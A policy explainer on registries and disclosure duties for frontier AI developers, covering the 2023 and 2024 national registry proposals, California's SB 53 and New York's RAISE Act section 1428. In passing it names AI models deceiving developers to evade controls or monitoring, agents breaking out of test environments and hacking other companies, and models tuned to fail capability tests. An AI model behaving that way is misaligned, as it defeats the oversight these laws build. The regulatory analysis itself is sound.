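# Registries and Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Developers

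## What a registry of AI developers is and how one can be designed

A registry of AI developers is an official list of the companies that train the most capable AI models, or of the models themselves. A public body compiles and keeps the list using information the companies file. Governments have long kept such lists for medical devices, pesticides, chemicals, securities and foreign agents. AI registries are newer and rarer. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that China announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021. The article of state law behind New York's registry of large frontier developers takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). California requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents but keeps no list of developers.

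### Frontier models and the people who build them

Legislators use the word *frontier* for the most capable models, and two US states have tied it to the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *foundation model* as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repeats these definitions almost word for word.

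*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) bases its case for identifying frontier AI developers on *legibility*, a term from James Scott's work on the modern state. Officials can tax, regulate or sue only the people and things they can identify. Frontier models are not very legible. They have no fixed use, so no existing regulator is responsible for them, and even their makers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about them. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but academic and public laboratories cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model and experiment on it, so officials know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them. McKernon and colleagues add some more modest uses for a registry: it shows which models a new rule would cover, gives officials someone to call in an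 emergency, and forces a government to hire people who can understand the entries.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are less enthusiastic about registries in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Registries cost money to run and enforce, and in their view the benefit is clearest where a government decision depends on the information. They want regulators to establish first that missing information is what prevents good rules. They also worry that filing duties would slow the open research that produces much of the public knowledge about these models. That worry has less force at 10^26 operations, a scale few academic groups can pay for.

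### Four instruments that go by similar names

People often say "registration" when they mean something stricter or looser. The word is used for four separate measures, and a law can contain any combination of them.

With a **registry**, the developer files an entry and then continues its work. Guha and colleagues compare this to ticking a box. Most registries rely on *self-registration*, in which the developer decides that the rule covers it and files its own entry, without the registry's operators seeking it out.

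When an activity requires a **licence**, it is illegal until an official has reviewed and approved the applicant. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND both spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The development licence could depend on having security against theft in place before a training run starts. The paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. Federal policy has since moved away from licensing. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, according to the Hoover Institution, ruled out interpreting the order as authorising mandatory licensing.

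A **duty to publish** requires a developer to make information public. It is one form of *disclosure duty*, a legal obligation to publish information or give it to an authority, with or without a registry. In California, a large frontier developer must post a *frontier AI framework* on its website, which documents its protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property because a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also post a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model.

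A **duty to report incidents** lies dormant until something goes wrong. Both states use the term *critical safety incident*, which covers four events:

1. somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
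4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone is not, on its own, a critical safety incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

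In practice, these instruments overlap. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who act for foreign principals must register with the Department of Justice and also file copies of the material they distribute, which the public can read. Guha and colleagues point out that some schemes with "registration" in the name work as licences, because an official has to approve the entry. Whether anyone in government can refuse an entry is therefore a better test than the scheme's name. The instruments also work better together. For example, an agency that receives two incident reports can use a registry to tell whether they concern the same model and whom to call about it.

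### Seven design choices

Whoever drafts a registry has to settle these questions:

1. Who must register?
2. What do they file?
3. What does the public see?
4. When must they update it?
5. Who checks it?
6. Who may complain, and with what evidence?
7. What happens to those who break the rules?

The first is the hardest. An advantage of a computing-power threshold is that developers can work out roughly where they stand before training begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, still consider it a bad proxy. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its answers improved the longer it computed on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. It is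 also unclear whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or whether to count lost work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Each open question gives developers room to stay just under the threshold. Guha and colleagues give a precedent from hardware, where Nvidia responded to US export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit.

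A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen. There is no agreed way to measure such abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a company's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could tune a model to fail the official test while keeping the underlying skill.

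The remaining option is a financial threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. New York moved partway towards this when it replaced a computing threshold with a revenue threshold in its definition of a large frontier developer, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A revenue threshold is easier to enforce because accountants already audit revenue. But revenue and spending thresholds cover different companies. A start-up that spends billions on training before it sells anything would be covered by a spending threshold, but under both state laws it is a frontier developer and not a large one. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

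A filing can contain as little as a name and an address. The 2023 and 2024 proposals for national model registries went much further and covered the model's size, its training data and the results of safety tests. A registry that asks only about released models would miss those that a company uses only in-house, for example to automate its own research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask for information on these in-house models and sort it into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

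The proposals differ slightly on how much should be public. Hadfield wants filings to be confidential to the government, much as tax returns are. McKernon and colleagues agree, except that anybody should be able to look up whether a given model is registered. They cite commercial secrets and safety, since test results could show a malicious reader what a model is good for. The two states combine publication with confidential filing. Developers may redact published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. They submit summaries of risk from internal use to a state office in confidence.

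An *update duty* requires the developer to correct or renew what it has disclosed, at fixed intervals, when something changes, or both. Foreign agents in the US file a supplement every six months and report changes in between. McKernon and colleagues propose a review of each registry entry twice a year. Under the state laws, a large developer must review its framework at least yearly, publish any material modification within 30 days, and, by default, submit its summaries of internal-use risk every three months. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and colleagues ask whether governments should receive information sooner or more often than other recipients.

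Someone then has to check whether the entries are true. *Monitoring* means checks that the authority makes on its own initiative, such as sampling entries or demanding documents. The US programme for dangerous biological agents and toxins monitors strictly, inspecting registered laboratories and running background checks on key staff. Guha and colleagues doubt that agencies would have the powers or staff to do this for AI, because only an in-depth audit could test some claims. They also worry about the number of entries, citing the more than 120,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. A registry limited to frontier developers would hardly have that problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such companies in the United States, few enough for an agency with the expertise to examine every one.

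The alternative to monitoring is *complaint-based enforcement*, which starts when an outsider or an employee reports a suspected breach. California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The state office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Because this channel is for incidents, a registry's designers also have to decide whether outsiders may challenge an entry, or the absence of one, and how much proof they need before the agency must act.

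Finally, a registry can be enforced through sanctions. Fines can be fixed, daily until the company complies, or a share of turnover. McKernon and colleagues prefer a share of turnover because a fixed sum that would ruin a university team would be trivial for a large laboratory. Sanctions can also include prison, as with foreign agent registration, where a wilful failure to register can bring up to five years. The authority can also remove a registrant from the registry.

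### When removal hurts

*Removal* means striking a registrant from the registry as a punishment. Doctors and lawyers who are removed lose their living because the law forbids them to practise unregistered. Without such a prohibition, removal would not by itself stop a registrant from working.

Suppose a developer called Ostrel has revenue of $2 billion a year and falsely states in its filing that outside evaluators tested its newest model. The authority finds out and removes Ostrel from the registry.

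If no benefits or permissions depend on being registered, Ostrel can keep selling the same model to the same customers after it is removed from the registry. It may even gain, since it no longer has to file updates, and the government then knows less about a company it has just caught lying. Removal might bring Ostrel some bad press if the registry is public, but not if it is confidential.

Now suppose that only registered developers may bid for government contracts, and that these contracts bring Ostrel $200 million a year. Removal from the registry would cost Ostrel only that revenue, and a rival without government customers would lose nothing. Ostrel can also calculate in advance whether to stay registered. If honest testing would delay a release and cost it $300 million, it would be better off outside the registry.

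Hadfield proposes a stronger arrangement, in which commercial buyers must check that a model is registered and face penalties if they don't, as employers do when they hire somebody without the right to work. Ostrel's business customers would then have to stop using the model. She calls this an "off-switch", and it would need software that lets a buyer confirm a model's status continually, perhaps at every request. But McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting individual users would waste public money, and Ostrel could still use the model internally, where there is no buyer to check.

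A ban on unregistered activity also closes that gap. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If an authority could strike Ostrel off under a rule like that, Ostrel would have to stop all such work there. Removal would then be very close to revoking a licence, even though nobody reviewed Ostrel before it registered. Ostrel's customers would also lose their service, so an agency might well hesitate to remove a developer for anything short of a grave breach, and it would need fines for lesser ones.

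Every version of a registry raises two doubts. The first is about *lag*, the time between a change in the facts and its appearance in the developer's disclosures. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and put them to new internal uses, so an entry that was accurate when filed may describe a model no longer in use by the time an official reads it. The second is about evidence. If an agency does little monitoring, enforcement depends on complainants, but the facts they would need (how much computing a training run took, which tests the company ran, what it does with a model internally) are protected by trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements. Employees may have those facts but risk their jobs by passing them on, and outsiders may have only the published documents and the behaviour of the released model.

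## The 2023 and 2024 proposals for national model registries

Gillian Hadfield first proposed a national registry of AI models in a short article in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Her co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In September 2024, she and three co-authors expanded the idea into a detailed design in a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, with help from Cuéllar and O'Reilly.

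### The 2023 article

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country register generative models slightly beyond GPT-4 in size and capability. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, perhaps starting under existing export-control law. Developers would have to tell that office, in confidence, how large each model was, how and on what data they had trained it, and what they knew it could do. The company would keep the model and the training files. The draft EU AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database and attached further duties to them.

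A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, with de-registration as the minimum. It would also be illegal for companies, individuals or governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. De-registration would therefore be severe, because existing users would immediately be breaking the law if they kept using the model, and the article sets out no grace period for them.

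Hadfield and her co-authors also expected registration to show which developers were willing to comply. Because the duty is so light, law enforcement would have a reason to look more closely at any company caught evading it.

### What the 2024 report asks developers to file

McKernon and colleagues would require registration for any model that passed 10^26 computing operations in training, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10^12 *active parameters*, the adjustable numbers the model uses on a typical input. For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the computing threshold drops to 10^23. They chose thresholds that no model deployed before 2024 would meet, and they knew these would become outdated. By the estimates they cite, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every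 eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with between a sixth and an eighth of the computing, well under the threshold.

Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. This is later than in other industries. Drug makers in the US register before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before they start manufacturing. McKernon and colleagues give practical reasons for the later timing. Laboratories build many models that they never release, and early in development they can't report a model's final capabilities or how much computing it used. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing, but leave this to later policy. Models used only in-house would therefore not be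 registered.

| Subject | What the developer files | Limits on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, contacts, model names, release dates | Ownership, revenue and major clients are optional extras |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can get the weights, data or code | None |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | None |
| Training computing | Total operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10% | None |
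| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text or genetic data | No sources or copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, layers, notable innovations | Not enough detail to copy the model |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity; any cloud provider | No locations or detailed equipment lists |
| Security | Measures that protect weights, data and source code | No compulsory standard at first |
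| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | No duty to run any test |
| Functions | Main purposes and major alternative uses, in plain language | No exhaustive list of uses |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators the company tracks after release, and its planned responses | No direct government monitoring at first |

Developers change their models constantly, and GPT-3 alone grew into a group of at least fifty models. To avoid a full filing for each variant, under the report's proposal a developer could register a family of models and describe only the most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a full filing if its size, compute or data exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20%. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. All members of a family would have to share the same openness and security terms, which would discourage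 a company from putting all its models into one family.

Under the 20% rule, a new version of a model could be far more capable than its predecessor and still need only a new name in the registry, because, as McKernon and colleagues note, fine-tuning takes little computing and can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They would also apply a 20% rule to scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but concede that reliable tests of this kind don't exist yet.

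The twice-yearly review is meant to catch changes that produce no new version, such as weaker security around an old model. The proposal rejects quarterly updates because they would be a constant burden on laboratories, and yearly updates because entries would be out of date by the end of the year. Even with twice-yearly reviews, a change made the day after a review could go unrecorded for six months.

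### How customers take the place of inspectors

The 2024 report proposes enforcing registration mainly by taking away the market for unregistered models, with fines on developers as a second line of enforcement. Suppose that Ostrel, the imaginary developer, releases a model above the threshold without registering it, and a phone maker wants to build the model into its handsets.

1. The registry runs a public search page where each registered model has a unique identifier. It also gives developers a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Ostrel's model has neither.
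2. The law requires the phone maker to check. If it uses an unregistered model that should be on the list, it pays a fine that grows with the scale of its use and with its turnover.
3. To protect itself, the phone maker asks Ostrel to guarantee in the contract that the model is registered, or that it falls below the thresholds.
4. Ostrel cannot honestly give that guarantee, so it must register or lose the sale. If it lies, it also risks a lawsuit from its own customer.

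McKernon and colleagues base customers' duty to check that a model is registered on similar duties for banks, which must verify their customers' identities, and pharmacies, which must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. They argue that this would make enforcement less dependent on staffing, because customers would check a model as part of buying it, whereas a tax authority catches only as many evaders as its auditors have time for. The duty could start six to twelve months after the registry opens, to give businesses time to learn the rules.

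But the phone maker's check shows only that an entry exists, not that it is true. If there is no entry, the phone maker has to take Ostrel's word that the model didn't need one, because only Ostrel knows how much computing it used. Somebody must also catch the customers who never check, who far outnumber developers. An official could probably find an unregistered developer, by contrast, just by reading the news, because so few companies work at the frontier.

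The scheme makes more sense for foreign developers. Hadfield points out that they would, in practice, have to register to gain access to the market. A government that can't collect a fine from an unregistered company abroad can still fine its own businesses for buying from that company.

### Confidentiality and false filings

McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be confidential to protect commercial secrets and dangerous test results, and because companies that could see each other's progress might race and neglect safety. They also expect a closed registry to be easier to establish because it would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal complications and less resistance from the laboratories. Less scrutiny is a doubtful advantage for a registry with no inspectors, because academics, rival developers and former employees, the outsiders most likely to recognise a false figure, would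 never see it.

The report proposes fines for false filings, with larger amounts for serious or repeated violations. It does not repeat the 2023 threat of de-registration. Its precedents include Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion (4.6% of annual turnover) for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion for software that cheated emissions tests. But a regulator can't measure how many operations went into a finished model the way it can measure a car's exhaust on a test bench. The report calls for the computing figure to be within 10% of "an independent assessment", yet it doesn't assign anyone to make one, and it mentions government audits only as something that later rules might add. A developer that understated its computing by half would face little risk of being caught unless an employee reported it.

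### Objections and replies

A registry of trade secrets is an obvious target for thieves. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite a breach discovered in 2015, in which hackers took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Their main protection is to collect less. The government would never hold the weights, and the form leaves out the location of data centres and the details needed to reproduce a model. But they would ask for the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Those results would include successful attempts to get past the model's safeguards, which a thief would find valuable even without the weights.

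Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into the scheme. The developer of a closed model can cut off access if it turns out to be dangerous, but de-registering an open one would come too late because nobody can recall the copies. McKernon and colleagues would have the registry record exactly which parts of a model are open, and they expect governments to demand more proof of safety before such a release. Hadfield leaves undecided whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal work should have to check the registry. Relying on sources from mid-2025, she notes that these models were still considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the proposed threshold. The question will arise once somebody releases one large enough to exceed it.

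Critics also suspect that registration is a first step towards licensing. The 2024 report denies that a registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation and says that stricter rules should follow only if evidence shows a need. But it also lists licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the measures a registry could make possible, and the 2023 article calls registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. The critics have therefore described the plan correctly, and their disagreement with its supporters is about whether governments would wait for evidence before imposing stricter rules.

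Hadfield's 2026 paper gives the critics another argument. She proposes letting the government suspend a registration when it detects a serious enough risk, even if the developer has filed honestly. For example, if one company disclosed a dangerous ability that its rivals had not yet looked for in their own models, officials could halt the rivals' models too. A power to withdraw permission on safety grounds, and not only for breaking the filing rules, brings the plan even closer to licensing.

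*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes a related complaint about cost. It argues that licensing needs a capable agency and clear criteria, that it can favour rich companies over small ones, and that many of these problems also affect registration. Cuéllar, one of the registry's original proposers, co-wrote the longer article behind the brief (Guha and colleagues), which raises some of these doubts. McKernon and colleagues reply that their proposal has a light form and high thresholds, and say that future rules should take care not to overload smaller organisations.

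### Registering models or registering companies

Both proposals make the model the unit of registration. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the company instead. The complicated rules about model families are an argument for this approach, because nobody would need to decide whether an altered model was a new one. A large developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

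Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to screen out a saboteur. It might also own a capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each could look acceptable in its own registry entry, but the two could be dangerous together. McKernon and colleagues take many of their examples from drug regulation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think banking is the better comparison, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it ships, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight.

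One objection to a company spending threshold is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for small companies whose models become dangerous. The 2024 report handles this somewhat better, since its 10^23 threshold could cover a specialised biology model from a firm that spends far less than $1 billion a year.

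A model registry also allows narrower sanctions, because an official can suspend one model and leave the developer's other products running. Removing the whole company from a list could stop all of them. A registry can combine the two approaches by registering the company and listing its current models under its name. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a mixed rule sensible as an intermediate step. Under this rule, a company would be regulated once it had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, and its duties would then cover all its risky activities.

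### Later proposals and laws

Hadfield has since extended the idea to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In her February 2026 paper, she suggests that anyone who deals with an agent could be legally required to check its registration. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a less strict version from a workshop that August. An agent would carry an identifier, like a licence plate, that a third-party registry could trace to a responsible person or company. Checking it would be optional, and the system would need no new law or public agency, whereas the 2023 registry was supposed to work through compulsion.

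The same article proposes that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how their models behave in use. Some figures, such as how often agents tried to escape their controls, would come from inside the company, so the cards could cover internal use that the 2024 filing form misses.

The laws in California and New York place most duties on the developer as a whole, much like Ball and Ramakrishnan's mixed rule. The confidential filings under these laws resemble those in the registry proposals. New York's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement resembles the ban on unregistered models proposed in 2023, but it applies to developers, not their customers.

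## New York's registry of large frontier developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring the act close to California's SB 53 and add the registry.

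A new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will run the registry. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

### Section 1428, clause by clause

The registry provisions are in a single section of the General Business Law, section 1428. The New York State Senate's published text opens with a ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The ban also applies to a developer that has filed a statement but hasn't paid its share of the registry's costs.

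The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A California company therefore almost certainly has to register if New Yorkers can use its model online. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research, and so is Empire AI, the state's shared computing project.

A company can become a large frontier developer in a single day, and there is no grace period. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passed $500 million in revenue in 2027 would come under the section on January 1, 2028, probably before its 2027 accounts were final. A company that already meets the revenue test but has no frontier model comes under the section when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

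The second clause lets DIGIT prescribe the form and ask for information beyond what the law lists. The developer must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of a frontier model changes hands, or when the reported information materially changes, whichever comes first.

The third clause sets the minimum contents:

1. the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
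2. its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
3. its main owners;
4. a first, second and third contact, who must field questions from DIGIT and other government bodies.

Private companies must disclose more of their owners than public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who own 50% or more. Few listed companies have an owner that large, so many of these lists will be empty. US securities law partly fills this gap, because it already requires large shareholders of listed companies to disclose their stakes.

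The four items do not include a developer's models. A developer could train three new frontier models in a year and its statement would still be accurate, unless DIGIT adds models to the form. New York's registry therefore lists companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer, and is much less detailed than the one McKernon and colleagues designed. The omission of models also makes one renewal rule rather odd, because a developer that sells a frontier model has to renew its statement but need not mention the sale in it.

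Under the fourth clause, the department divides the cost of administering the law among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The clause doesn't give a basis for the division, so the department will have to decide whether a company with $50 billion in revenue pays the same as one with $600 million.

The fifth clause lets DIGIT fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file a required statement or correct false information. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid share of the costs, but the clause adds no surcharge for paying late.

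This clause is loosely drafted. It applies to anyone who runs a "large frontier model" in part in New York, but the law never defines "large frontier model". It also leaves unclear whether the fine for a false entry runs from the day of filing or the day somebody points out the error. If it runs from the later date, a developer could leave a false list of owners in place for a year, correct it when DIGIT noticed, and owe almost nothing.

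DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The clause does not specify whether the list will show addresses and owners. The law exempts incident reports and reports on internal use from the state's freedom-of-information rules, but not disclosure statements, so a journalist could at least request one.

### Whether a lapsed statement works like removal

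Section 1428 does not let DIGIT remove a developer from the list, even if the developer hides an incident or breaks its own safety rules. But the prohibition applies to developers without a *current* statement, so a lapsed statement could in theory have the same effect as removal.

Suppose that Ostrel, the imaginary developer with $2 billion in revenue, is a private company, and that an investment fund buys 6% of it on March 3. A new owner above the 5% line is almost certainly a material change, so Ostrel has to renew its statement. The section doesn't specify how many days it has to do so. Under a literal reading, the statement stops being current the moment the sale closes, and Ostrel breaks the law by serving New York customers the next morning. A more lenient reading would allow Ostrel a reasonable time to renew. DIGIT could settle the question with a rule, because the law gives it broad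 rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no comparable power.

On the literal reading, Ostrel is now barred from operating in the state, as a developer struck off by an authority would be. But unlike a doctor who has lost her licence for malpractice, Ostrel can end the lapse whenever it likes by submitting a form, and no clause allows DIGIT to reject a complete and truthful one.

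A lapse is also unrelated to safety, since a developer with a poor safety record satisfies section 1428 if its list of shareholders is accurate. The penalty for a lapse is a daily fine rather than a shutdown. If Ostrel filed its new statement on June 1, 90 days after the sale, DIGIT could fine it at most $90,000.

The Attorney General might also be able to ask a court to order Ostrel to stop, because the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. A judge seems very unlikely to cut off a widely used model over one omitted shareholder. An order against a developer that refused to register seems more plausible, and the prohibition may matter most in that situation.

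Customers might not notice a lapse. The public list covers developers that "have filed" statements, which includes developers whose statements have expired, and DIGIT has no instruction to delete or flag their entries. Customers also have no duty to consult the list, although the 2023 and 2024 proposals would have required them to.

### The other filings

Information about models and their risks reaches the public and the state through separate filings, each with its own deadline.

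| Filing | Who files | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before working in the state; every two years; on sale of a model or material change | The public list gives at least the developer's name |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
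| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours | DIGIT and agencies it chooses |
| Emergency notice | All frontier developers | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | DIGIT and agencies it chooses |

The framework is the most important of these documents, because a large developer must follow it as well as publish it. It has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't say how strict any of this must be, so a developer can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little, although the public can see what it promised.

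A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a new transparency report, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A company that retrains its model every few weeks could set a high threshold and publish a new report only once or twice a year. Smaller developers need to report only the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outsiders took part in them.

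The 72-hour period for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer determines that one has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't postpone its report by keeping an investigation open. A separate 24-hour notice goes to the police or another body that can respond to the danger. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which draws on DIGIT's official page, reports that a developer that sends this notice must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours.

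A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so a hurried first account could remain the only one on file. DIGIT could fix this, because the law allows it to consider requiring further information after an incident.

Some alarming events may fall outside the definition of an incident. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several recent cases of AI agents breaking out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacking other companies. A break-out that injures nobody would usually count as an incident only if the model had also deceived its developer, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

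Of the regular filings about models, only the quarterly summaries are never made public. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the department's current guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter. An assessment that a developer finished on January 2 could therefore reach DIGIT on April 30, almost four months later. A developer may ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it in writing. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that its readers consider negotiating a less frequent schedule, which could make the delay longer.

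A summary submitted on time is still a company's account of its own assessment. The law doesn't require developers to submit the assessment itself, and it doesn't expressly authorize DIGIT to inspect a laboratory or demand its test records. The department may have other investigative powers. DIGIT can also require additional reports by rule, but until it does, it will monitor developers mostly by reading what they send.

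### Reports from the public and from employees

Members of the public can report incidents to DIGIT without proof. The radio station WRFA describes these as reports of suspected incidents, which DIGIT may pass on to other authorities.

Most outsiders will still find the required details hard to provide. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack might know the date and the damage but not which model carried it out or whether the developer had released that model. The law doesn't require DIGIT to reply to whoever sent the report.

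The law creates no equivalent channel for complaints about the registry. Someone who believes a developer has failed to register, or has left an owner off its statement, can write to DIGIT, but there is no procedure for handling the letter and no deadline for an answer. Private parties cannot sue under the act either.

Employees are better placed to know what happened. In September 2026, the office of Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Unlike California's SB 53, the RAISE Act has no clause protecting employees who make such reports, so workers in New York would have to rely on whatever protection other laws provide.

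From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders, with incident information combined and names removed. Readers will be able to learn how many incidents DIGIT reviewed, but perhaps not which companies had them. Because there are so few frontier developers, DIGIT may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

### The daily fine and the larger penalties

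A developer that never registered would accumulate $365,000 in daily fines over a year. The smallest company that section 1428 covers has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so the fines would be about 0.07% of its revenue. For Ostrel, with $2 billion, they would be under 0.02%.

The fine is a weak deterrent, but putting names and addresses on the registration form takes little effort. A developer also can't save its share of the running costs by failing to register, because DIGIT can recover that share along with the fine. The share could even be larger than the fine. If administering the law cost $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would owe $1 million. A developer would therefore need some other motive for refusing to register, such as hiding an investor or challenging the law in court.

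The low fine is a bigger problem for the accuracy of entries. A developer that registers and then neglects its entry risks a fine of $1,000 a day, and only if DIGIT spots the lapse, gives notice, holds a hearing and decides to act. Clinical trials are a discouraging precedent, since US law has long allowed daily fines for missing results but officials have rarely imposed them.

A separate set of penalties covers the more serious duties. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These apply if the developer:

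- fails to publish or send in a document that complies with the law;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

The statute allows a court to impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as starting at that amount.

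For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. If a developer skipped four quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a violation, the total could reach $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.02% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

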